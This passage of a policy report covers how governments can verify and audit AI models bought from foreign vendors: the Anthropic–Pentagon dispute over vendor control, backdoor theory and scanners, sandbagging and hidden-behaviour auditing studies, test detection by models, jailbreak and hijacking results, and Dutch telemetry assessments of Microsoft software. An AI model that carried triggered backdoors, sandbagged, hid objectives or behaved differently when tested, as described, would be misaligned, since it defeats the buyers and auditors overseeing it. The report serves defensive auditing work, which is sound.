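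These methods work best for a ministry that rents an open-weight model from a cloud company, because the ministry can obtain the reference weights. For a closed model such as GPT or Claude, the buyer has no independent copy. It can save a set of answers on the day it accepts the service and compare later answers with them. This may reveal that the model has changed, but it cannot show that the original was the model named in the contract.

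A dishonest provider could also try to recognise the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Mixing the tests with ordinary work makes this harder. Or the provider could substitute a cheaper model for only a small share of requests, which leaves a smaller difference for the test to detect. Cai and colleagues examined such evasions in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) and found that tests based only on text are weak against subtle or adaptive substitution.

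Stronger proof requires the provider's help. Cryptographers have designed proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer, but in 2024 Gao and colleagues considered them far too slow for large language models, citing one that took 41 minutes for a single prediction by a small image model. Attestation, in which protected hardware reports the hash of the weights it has loaded, is more practical, but the buyer has to trust the chipmaker.

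### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, produced an unusually detailed public record of what a vendor can do to a model after delivery. Both parties are American, but a foreign buyer faces the same technical question. Much of the evidence is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

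American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used a dedicated version called Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not drop those two restrictions. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a legal label for suppliers who might sabotage national security systems.

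The Pentagon's main justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during combat, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. On 17 March he told the court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would change or shut off the model before or during an operation.

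Anthropic replied that it could do neither. Its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, said that once the company supplies the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, it cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or see the prompts. Claude Gov contains a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. The model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that, in an April filing to a different court, Anthropic also denied having any kind of kill switch.

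The Pentagon then changed its argument. In his next statement, a week after his first, Michael discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update, and that real-time access was not the department's true concern. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for public criticism, and that nobody disputed that Anthropic had no access to deployed models. She also noted that many defence IT vendors could hide unwanted functions in an update.

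The federal appeals court in Washington considered a second designation, made under another law, and ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national security work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). At the hearing in May, he and Judge Neomi Rao had suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's lack of trust in the vendor could be enough to justify the designation (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Case: Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

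The two rulings reach opposite results, but they are compatible on the technical point, because a vendor with no access to a delivered copy still decides what goes into the next one. Katsas worries about how Anthropic might design a model, while Lin's finding concerns what the company can do to a model already in place.

The finding about access is stronger evidence than a company's denial, because the Pentagon controlled the networks, had strong reason to look for a back channel, and stopped arguing that one existed. The finding applies only to that deployment. In June, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for customers around the world within hours, which it could do because they were using copies on servers it could control.

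Contract terms can also make a customer dependent on a vendor that has no technical control over the model. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two restrictions. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms, so Claude Gov would have kept running without the call, but a customer that keeps its contracts would have had to wait for an answer. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticises Lin for giving too little weight to this kind of uncertainty. The uncertainty is a good reason to negotiate different terms or choose another vendor, which Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to do, but it is not evidence that Anthropic would sabotage a model.

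### A directive against vendor control

On 5 June 2026, while the cases were under way, Trump signed a directive on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It orders agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can block, switch off or weaken an AI system that American forces rely on, or significantly change it without the government's knowledge and consent. According to Fudan University, the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* links this clause to the Anthropic dispute.

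The directive lets agencies meet this requirement "through contractual clauses or other means". A contract can forbid a company to switch off a model and require damages if it does, but the company can still switch the model off as long as it runs on the company's servers. An agency that takes the directive literally would need a delivered copy that works without the vendor's keys or servers. Even then, the vendor could put an unwanted change into the next version, which the agency would have to find by testing. The directive orders officials to develop standard test methods within 120 days and to review purchasing so that agencies can quickly adopt models from several vendors. It also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, but allows waivers of up to a year.

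Seven days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department issued the order that cut foreign users off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The United States had just demanded a protection for its own forces that its allies turned out to lack. A foreign government could copy the clause into its own contracts, but the clause would not bind the supplier's government.

### What open weights leave unsolved

A state can download published weights today, and having its own copy protects it from a provider shutting off the model better than any promise could. An export order can block new downloads, but it does not disable a file on a ministry's own disks. The ministry can keep the same version for years, check its hash, adapt it to local needs and run it without an internet connection.

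The ministry still depends on others for the next version. A developer that publishes one model can keep the following one closed, and a state that cannot afford to train a competitor can do nothing about it. Fine-tuning can add knowledge of new laws or a local language to an old model, but it will not make it a leading one. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that open weights are a more capable fallback than people commonly assume, but also a more politically exposed one. The best ones are Chinese, and allies or its own parliament may press a government not to use them.

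A state that runs an open-weight model also needs chips, which usually come from an American company. An export ban would leave existing machines running but could stop the state from replacing them, so open weights protect better against a sudden cut-off than against a long one.

Staff can also come to depend on a particular model. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that replacing a model on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Wei and Shu warn that an organisation's habits and expectations gradually adjust to its main supplier's model. They propose converting every model's output to a common format and keeping the rules for approval and escalation in software that the state owns. Staff could then change models with less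 disruption. A ministry could also give its fallback model some real work every week, so that staff learn what it does badly before they need it.

A state that runs its own model also has to provide its own safeguards. The British and American assessors found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Moonshot AI warns that the model may make unexpected decisions for the user when instructions are ambiguous, and advises operators to set explicit limits. A matching hash would confirm that a ministry has the file Moonshot AI published, but it would not show what the model learned to do in training.

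## Testing a delivered model for hidden behaviour

A state that holds a model's weights can decide where the model runs and when it changes, but the model's behaviour still comes from training that someone else carried out. An inspector of ordinary software can look for the line of code that treats one customer differently, whereas the equivalent in a model may be spread across billions of weights. The state therefore has to test the model by questioning it and, where possible, by examining what happens inside it.

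### Values, biases and backdoors

Developers openly train some values and refusals into their models. American companies publish policies on the requests their models should refuse, and Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". A buyer can read these policies or rules and ask the model about the subjects they cover.

Bias can also arise unintentionally. Models pick up associations from their training text, and training on one subject can change how a model handles another. No document will record such a bias, but it usually shows up as a statistical difference across many ordinary requests.

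A backdoor is a behaviour that someone deliberately trained into a model to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes an experiment by Anthropic in which a model behaved normally until the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. Several kinds of safety training failed to remove the backdoor. Ordinary testing is unlikely to expose a backdoor, because whoever planted it can choose a trigger that testers would never type.

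### American tests of Chinese models

Some of the most detailed public tests of foreign models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results.

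CAISI tested the models as agents, which carry out tasks for a user, by giving them malicious instructions meant to divert them from those tasks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on American frontier models. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

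The result on party narratives probably reflects what DeepSeek trained its models to say. The hijacking and jailbreak results show that the models' defences are weak. Weak defences matter to a ministry because any outsider could exploit them, but they are not evidence of a hidden purpose.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which cut foreign users off from Anthropic's models in June 2026. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the DeepSeek evaluation "shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Governments elsewhere could apply the same reasoning to American models. But CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese developers, reporting in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. It had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst.

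CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from the company formerly called Zhipu AI, which markets sovereign AI systems to foreign governments. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. None of the publicly available attacks it tried hijacked the model. Other governments could download the same weights and repeat part of this work, although some of CAISI's benchmarks are private.

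The language of a test can change its result. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a 2025 model from Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of party talking points when it answered in Chinese but only 7% in English. The figures for Spanish and Arabic were lower still. Testing this model only in English would have missed most of the censorship, so a ministry should test a model in every language its staff and citizens will use.

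These reports are weak evidence about hidden behaviour, because CAISI mostly measured other things. The DeepSeek V4 Pro report covers capability and cost. The GLM-5.2 report covers capability, hijacking and the refusal of dangerous requests, and has no section on political bias or backdoors. In November, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models' behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. The report also calls for an American alternative to these models, so it is not neutral, but the warning would apply to a model from any country.

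Britain's AI Security Institute has tested American models. According to NIST, the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested one before its release, and the institute later helped attack the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. A test of safeguards shows whether a user can get harmful help from a model, but not whether the model favours its maker's government. A buyer that suspects such favouritism needs to compare how the model treats different countries and customers.

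### Less secure code for some customers

A small drop in quality for certain customers could do more damage than political slogans, because the customers might never notice it. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, reports a test for this. CrowdStrike gave 50 coding tasks to DeepSeek-R1 with 121 combinations of irrelevant details about the customer, and sent each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. An AI model graded the code. It was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code on a sample of 85 answers that a person had also graded.

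Lawfare reports that 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code when the prompt had no added details, compared with 16% for a Western open model. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though it works out at 43%. Each of the 121 combinations produced only 250 answers, and some would look unusual by chance. The finding is more convincing because mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, all led to significantly less secure code.

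DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. It often planned a complete answer in its reasoning and then refused to give it. CrowdStrike ran the published weights without any outside filter, so a state that downloads the model also gets this behaviour.

CrowdStrike sells protection against hackers and benefits from attention to insecure code, but it describes its method in enough detail for others to repeat much of the test. It thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code. It tentatively suggests that training in party values gave the model negative associations with certain groups, which affected unrelated work. An attacker could exploit the flaws whatever their cause, but the cause matters more when a buyer decides whether to trust the developer's next model.

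Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, reports a similar result for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, whose code was 19% more likely to be hackable when the prompt described the customer as an American defence contractor. This is closer to what a foreign ministry should worry about, because the relevant detail was the customer's identity. A ministry can check for this by giving a model the same tasks many times, under the ministry's name and under a neutral one.

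### What the undetectability theorems prove

Comparing answers works for detecting a bias that affects many requests, but a backdoor may affect only one request in a billion. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some cases no practical test can find such a backdoor. In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside company to train a program for approving loans, and the company keeps a secret way to get any application approved by changing a few digits of the amount requested.

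The loan program is a classifier, h, which assigns each input x to one of two classes, +1 or −1. A backdoored version, h*, comes with a secret key. Anyone with the key can turn an input x into a very similar input x′ for which

h*(x′) = −h*(x)

Let T be a test that outputs 1 when it raises an alarm. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test T, the difference

|Pr[T(h) = 1] − Pr[T(h*) = 1]|

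is negligibly small. In other words, the test raises the alarm about equally often for clean and backdoored classifiers. An efficient test is one whose running time does not explode as the classifier grows.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that anyone who trains a classifier can give it a backdoor that testers cannot detect if they see only inputs and outputs. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and almost all modern cryptography relies on them. The trigger works like a digital signature, so a tester is no more likely to find it by chance than to forge a signature.

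For two simple types of neural network, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even the full weights and the training data would not help the tester. The dishonest trainer follows the agreed training method exactly and tampers only with the random numbers that method uses. The proof for one type assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are infeasible to solve, and the proof for the other assumes the same of a statistical problem called sparse PCA.

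Goldwasser and colleagues' result for outside testers means that a buyer cannot rule out a backdoor just by questioning a model, however many questions the buyer asks. The theorems do not show that any model on the market has a backdoor, or that a provider could hide one in a large language model from a buyer who has the weights. The two simple networks have a single hidden layer with random weights, while a language model has many layers and its developer adjusts the weights throughout training. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor of this kind would survive such training.

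A buyer could also try to disable a backdoor without finding it. It could supply the random numbers used in training and require proof that the trainer followed the agreed method, but this suits a buyer that already knows how to train the model and only needs computing power. Adding random noise to each input disrupts a trigger that depends on very small changes, but not one designed to withstand the noise. A little further training may have no effect, because a malicious provider can build a network that such training leaves unchanged.

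Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a defender with the weights can learn to recognise a backdoor's trigger from the same number of labelled examples that is enough to teach it to the model, because the defender can repeat the attacker's training. The proof covers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on contaminated training examples. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights fitted the theory.

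But the defender needs examples that trigger the backdoor, which a ministry won't have if it only suspects that one exists. Kaneko's result also does not cover an attacker who tampers with the weights directly or with the randomness of training. A provider could do either because it controls the whole process, so the result is more reassuring about outsiders who slip bad examples into the training data than about the provider itself.

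### How often auditors find planted behaviour

Researchers measure how well auditing works by planting a behaviour in a model and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is. In a 2025 Anthropic exercise, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how it was graded. But the teams knew there was something to find, and auditors have done worse in exercises that also included models with no planted behaviour.

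*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes such an exercise by Britain's AI Security Institute and its partners. Sandbagging means hiding abilities during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which performed badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

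The auditors first spent up to 160 person-hours studying the models' answers and internal signals. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three honest models. They then had another 80 person-hours and were allowed to train the models. Training exposed the sandbagger they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five correctly, slightly worse than chance. Taylor and colleagues caution that their sample is too small to estimate general error rates.

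Training on a single correctly answered test question restored the sandbagging models' full performance every time. It sometimes improved the other models too, so it was a poor way to identify sandbagging. A ministry that can train its own copy could still use this method to get better work from the model without knowing whether it had been sandbagging.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger sample. The researchers trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

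With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by giving the model many different pieces of text to continue, outside the usual chat format. Tools that examined or altered the model's internal signals helped less. On one of the easier groups of models, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, and on the groups with the strongest training against confession, they lowered it slightly. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group.

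The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so auditors could probably do better by late 2026. But allowing it ten guesses was generous. Every model had a behaviour to find, so the results don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a model that had none. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours added by brief extra training may be easier to find than those that develop more gradually.

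In one of the 14 behaviours, the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this. When the agent had the model write the user's side of the conversation as well, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent followed up this clue and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Hosted chat services often do not let customers control a model's input in this way, but a buyer with its own copy of the weights can always do so.

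Models can also recognise tests. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. A model with a hidden behaviour could therefore behave well during an inspection and differently afterwards. Real tasks from a ministry's files should be harder to recognise as a test than a public benchmark.

### Scanning the weights for backdoors

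Microsoft's scanner searches for a trigger without requiring the user to know what it is or what it does. The method relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. Suitable prompts can get a model to repeat fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner then ranks phrases by signs such as how strongly they dominate the model's attention and how much they reduce the variety of its answers. It need not recover the whole trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the backdoor.

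*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that always produced the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 20%. Backdoors that made a model write insecure code were harder to find because their output varied. The scanner recovered a working trigger in most, but not all, of six such models. This weakness matters because insecure code would be much more useful to an attacker than a fixed phrase.

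Microsoft tested models with up to 14 billion weights, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion. It recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a test for backdoors based on how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. The test detected every backdoor in the study, but at first it also flagged two of six clean models, which had been trained more slowly than the clean models used to set the alarm threshold. After a correction, it flagged none of the six and still detected all 50 backdoored models in that run. For one family of models, however, the threshold depends on a single clean example.

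The experiments used small models such as GPT-2, which dates from 2019. The test could help a ministry check a contractor's adaptation of a public model, because the ministry can obtain the original for comparison. It would be much less useful if the provider had trained the whole model and supplied no clean version.

Some methods find clues to a trigger without finding the trigger itself. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) picked out phrases such as "you are now deployed" for a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. None of the phrases set off the backdoor, so an auditor would still have had to work out the exact trigger.

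### What access to ask for, and what a clean result is worth

| Access | What it lets the buyer do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Chat with a hosted model | Compare answers across languages and customer names | Backdoors with rare triggers, and later changes to the model |
| Readable weights | Control the raw input, run scanners and repeat tests on a fixed copy | Backdoors that the scanners miss |
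| Readable weights and the right to retrain | Recover abilities that the model hides on known tasks | Whether the model was sandbagging |
| An earlier version and training records | Look for suspicious changes and contaminated examples | Whether the provider supplied everything |

A buyer should ask for readable weights and permission to retrain a copy for testing, because these allow the most useful checks. It should also ask for the model as it was before the provider adapted it for the customer. Providers of leading closed models will usually refuse to hand over weights. In that case, the buyer could ask to have its own experts test the model on the provider's premises, with control over the raw input and permission to run a scanner.

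The value of a clean scan depends on what the buyer is worried about. Suppose a ministry thinks there is a 2% chance that its model contains a simple backdoor with a fixed output. If a scanner misses 12% of such backdoors and never raises a false alarm, the chance after a clean scan is

(0.02 × 0.12) / (0.02 × 0.12 + 0.98) ≈ 0.0024

or about one in 400. But the 12% comes from experiments in which nobody was trying to defeat the scanner. A hostile provider could run the published method on its own model and deliver only a version that passed. A clean scan would then barely change the ministry's estimate.

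A clean result is stronger evidence when the ministry is looking for bias in how the model handles the ministry's ordinary work. If the ministry runs thousands of its own coding tasks under both its own name and a neutral one, and finds no difference in the security of the code, any remaining bias on similar tasks is probably small. It should repeat the comparison for each new version of the model.

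Because neither kind of test can rule out a rare trigger, the ministry also needs to limit what the model can do. An official who reads every draft letter will catch many kinds of bad output, but may not spot a subtle flaw in a long program. The ministry can check code with ordinary security tools and a model from a different developer before anyone installs it. It can also run the model on machines with no outside connection, so that a triggered model cannot directly send the ministry's files abroad.

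## Telemetry and the provider's access to data

Few ministries can run all their AI on isolated machines. A connected machine sends information back to the provider every day, even without a backdoor or an attack. Some of this is telemetry, the data a product sends its maker about how it is used and how it is running. A hosted model runs on the provider's servers, so the provider also receives everything users submit to it.

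### What goes back to the provider

Privacy Company's *Impact assessment shows privacy risks Microsoft Office ProPlus Enterprise* (2018) summarises a study that the consultancy did for the Dutch government. It divides the data into three kinds. Content data is the text of files and messages. Functional data is what a computer must send to use an online service, such as its network address. Diagnostic data is what the provider stores to analyse how people use the product. Privacy Company argues that a provider should not keep functional data unless it strictly needs to, for example for security.

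A prompt to a hosted model is both content and functional data. The provider needs it to produce the answer, but whether it needs the prompt afterwards is open to dispute.

| Data | What it can contain | Why the provider receives or keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Questions, drafts, whole files | Needs them to answer |
| Account and network metadata | Names, network addresses, login times | Needs them to connect and identify users |
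| Usage records | Who used which function, and when | Needs some for billing, wants the rest to improve the product |
| Crash reports | The computer's memory at the moment of failure, including open documents | Wants them to fix faults |
| Safety-monitoring logs | Prompts and answers kept for later checks | Wants them to detect misuse, and may make them a condition of service |

A foreign legal order can cover any of this data that the provider can reach, including files it stores for the customer in readable form. A buyer therefore has good reason to find out what data leaves its machines.

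### The Dutch tests of Office and Windows

SLM Rijk, an office in the Dutch justice ministry, negotiates with Microsoft for about 300,000 government workstations. In November 2018 it published Privacy Company's assessment of the Office programs installed on those machines. The assessment found that Microsoft was collecting data on how individual civil servants used Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook, without telling them. Microsoft recorded, for instance, when someone pressed the backspace key several times in a row. When someone looked up a word in the online spelling checker or translator, Microsoft could collect the sentences before and after it.

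Customers could not switch the collection off, and they could not read the data because Microsoft encoded it. The assessors therefore had to rely on Microsoft's figure of 23,000 to 25,000 types of event collected. Microsoft's engineers could add new types at any time. The company kept the data for between 30 days and 18 months, or longer if it thought this necessary.

*DPIA Windows 10 Enterprise v.1809 and preview v. 1903* (Nas and Terra, 2019), a data protection impact assessment, describes how an IT unit of the Dutch prison service tested the operating system underneath Office. The unit performed a civil servant's ordinary tasks on simulated computers, following a detailed script, and recorded all outgoing traffic during the tasks and for three days afterwards. The script was short and simple so that the testers could link each message to an action. Each session ran on a fresh machine so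 that data queued under one privacy setting would not appear in the results for another.

A recording of encrypted traffic shows where each message went, when, and how large it was. To read the messages, testers usually route them through a proxy, a program that sits between the computer and the internet. The proxy presents its own security certificate to the computer, decrypts each message, copies it, and re-encrypts it before sending it on. Microsoft prevented this with certificate pinning, which makes a program accept only certificates specified in advance. Pinning protects customers against eavesdroppers, but it also stops customers from reading what their own computers send.

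The testers therefore relied on Microsoft's Diagnostic Data Viewer, which shows telemetry before the computer sends it. Several apps, including Mail, Maps and Weather, detected the proxy and stopped working, so the testers could not capture their traffic.

At the lowest telemetry setting, called Security, the testers found 19 types of event and no text from files or emails. The events did contain identifiers for the user and the device, with precise times, so Microsoft could have linked them to a person. Some events did not seem to fit the purposes Microsoft had described. The testers at first saw no messages in the viewer at this setting and found the events only by analysing everything they had captured. When they disabled telemetry altogether, the computers still contacted Microsoft's servers. The testers blocked those addresses but did not examine what the messages contained.

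Nas and Terra concluded that the Security setting posed no high risk to civil servants' privacy, as long as administrators also stopped the Timeline feature from copying users' activity to Microsoft's cloud. This conclusion is reasonable for the traffic they could read, but they relied on Microsoft's own tool to see the contents.

### Reading the data before encryption

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) avoided this dependence by using a debugger, a tool that shows what a program is doing while it runs, to capture the telemetry before Windows encrypted it. Nas and Terra report that the behaviour BSI observed matched what the Dutch testers had seen in the viewer, and that they found no sign that the viewer left anything out. The match is useful independent support, but BSI did not publish the contents of the messages, so nobody could compare the two sets one by one.

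BSI's *SiSyPHuS Win10* also shows that such a test can soon go out of date. Each telemetry level switches on a set of data sources inside Windows, four at the Security level and 410 at the next one up. Microsoft controls the file that lists these sources and updates it often. Microsoft can therefore change what a level collects at any time, while the computer is running and without telling the user.

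The telemetry component could also run extra tools on Microsoft's instruction, including ones that copy the computer's entire memory. BSI could not get it to run arbitrary code in the version it studied. BSI found that the component's ability to run programs had grown significantly in a later version.

### What Microsoft changed

By May 2019 Microsoft had given administrators a choice of telemetry levels in Office, published documentation on the telemetry data, and extended its viewer to display it. Privacy Company's *New DPIA on Microsoft Office and Windows software* (2019) reports that the Dutch government also obtained a new contract. The contract allowed Microsoft to use the data only to provide and improve the service, keep it up to date, and keep it secure, and prohibited using it for advertising or profiling. The government also gained the right to audit Microsoft and committed to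 an independent audit every year.

Privacy Company then tested the new version. The telemetry no longer contained text from files, but the strictest setting, "Neither", differed little from the one above it. Microsoft had said that "Neither" would stop diagnostic data about the installed software. It now explained that it always collected two other kinds of diagnostic data, one about online features such as translation and the other about essential services such as licence checks. The test also showed that the Word, Excel and PowerPoint apps for Apple's mobile devices were sending usage data to an American marketing company that specialised in predicting behaviour. Microsoft had not told users about this.

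The Dutch got these results by testing the settings instead of relying on the documentation. They also had a very large contract to bargain with, which many governments and most city councils lack.

Better telemetry settings did not remove the risk from foreign legal orders. A later assessment, Privacy Company's *New DPIA for the Dutch government and universities on Microsoft Teams*, found no remaining high risks from diagnostic data if administrators followed its advice. It still found a high risk for very sensitive files in Microsoft's cloud, because American agencies might gain access to them.

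### The assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that drafts and summarises text inside Office, using an organisation's own files and emails. SLM Rijk's *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (December 2024) reported four high risks, which it traced mainly to a lack of openness at Microsoft. Government bodies had too little insight into the personal data that Microsoft said it needed to provide Copilot. SLM Rijk advised that they could not yet use Copilot in compliance with data protection law, though small pilots could continue. *Notitie m.b.t. DPIA MS Copilot* (2025), from IBD, the security service for Dutch municipalities, warned that Copilot stored prompts and answers and that it was unclear for how long.

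Microsoft then promised to keep personal data in its diagnostic records for no more than 18 months, with exceptions for security and other legal purposes. In September 2025, Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) rated two risks as medium and nine as low. The medium risks were inaccurate information about people in Copilot's output and the 18-month retention period, which the assessors considered excessive. They could not yet verify some of Microsoft's measures.

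The assessors intercepted Copilot's network traffic and found 208 types of telemetry event, according to PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist*. They also examined Microsoft's reply to a data subject access request, which European law lets people use to see the data a company holds about them. Such a request can reveal records on the provider's servers, which traffic monitoring cannot, but the provider compiles the reply. Some fields in this one were empty, and Microsoft said it did not collect that data.

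Michael Kimmijser of Microsoft wrote in May 2026 that the latest Dutch reassessment left the advice and the two medium risks unchanged (Kimmijser (2026), in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed*). Microsoft still keeps diagnostic data for up to 18 months. After more than a year of negotiation, the Dutch had much better information about Copilot but had not obtained a shorter retention period.

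These assessments take a lot of work. The 2025 update ran to 217 pages, and the Danish government's *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (Økonomistyrelsen, 2026) ran to 245. Small buyers can save much of this effort by starting from published assessments, provided they check which version and settings the assessors tested.

### The European Commission's use of Microsoft 365

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, began investigating the European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 in May 2021. In March 2024 it found that this use had broken data protection rules. It ordered the Commission to stop the resulting flows of data to Microsoft and its partners outside the EU, and to comply by 9 December 2024, according to ITPro's *European Commission falls foul of data protection regulations over Microsoft 365 use*. The Commission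 and Microsoft challenged the decision in court, according to Digital Watch's *EU reviews Microsoft 365 data compliance*.

The Commission sent a compliance report three days before the deadline. In July 2025, EDPS's *European Commission brings use of Microsoft 365 into compliance with data protection* (2025) announced that the Commission now met the requirements. The Commission had specified which personal data its use of Microsoft 365 involved, and for what purposes. In the lawyer Stefan Hessel's view, the decisive factor was Microsoft's "EU data boundary", its commitment to store and process European customers' data in Europe (Hessel, in *Proceedings closed*).

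The closing letter, EDPS (2025), refers to the compliance report, regular meetings, and explanations of measures "both already taken and foreseen". The letter is good evidence that the Commission had put its contracts and instructions in order, which was the legal question. It is weaker evidence of what Microsoft's servers do, because it relies on accounts from the Commission and Microsoft, and some of the measures were not yet in place. A month before the EDPS signed the letter, Microsoft's legal director in France testified that he could not guarantee that French data would be protected from American orders. His testimony is compatible with the letter, since a customer can comply with data protection law while its provider remains subject to a foreign court.

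### How customer-held keys work

A customer that holds its own encryption keys relies less on the provider's promises. Products differ in detail, but a typical system protects a stored file as follows.

1. The cloud service creates a new key for the file, called the data key, and encrypts the file with it.
2. The service sends the data key to a key system that the ministry runs outside the provider's cloud. That system encrypts the data key with a master key, which never leaves the ministry, and sends it back.
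3. The service stores the encrypted file together with the encrypted data key, and erases the readable data key.
4. When an official opens the file, the service sends the encrypted data key to the ministry. The ministry's system checks the request, decrypts the data key and returns it.
5. The service decrypts the file and displays it.

Between the third and fourth steps, the provider cannot read the data, and Chavez notes that an order to produce it would yield only encrypted files. The ministry's key system can also log every request, so its staff would notice if the service requested ten thousand data keys in one night. But they cannot see whether the service erases each data key, or whether it keeps copies of files it has decrypted.

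A hosted model can work only with decrypted files, because encrypted text looks like random characters. The ministry's key system therefore has to release the key for every file the model reads. An assistant like Copilot, which searches whatever its user is allowed to open, may need a large part of the archive in readable form, and the keys protect less as the ministry gives the assistant access to more files.

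Chavez adds that encryption generally does not hide metadata, so the provider can still see who used the service and when. Confidential computing is meant to keep the decrypted text hidden from the provider while the model processes it, but Chavez does not consider it a complete answer yet. A ministry can encrypt its most secret files on its own computers before uploading them and never release the key, but then the provider's model cannot use those files.

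### Anthropic's 30-day rule

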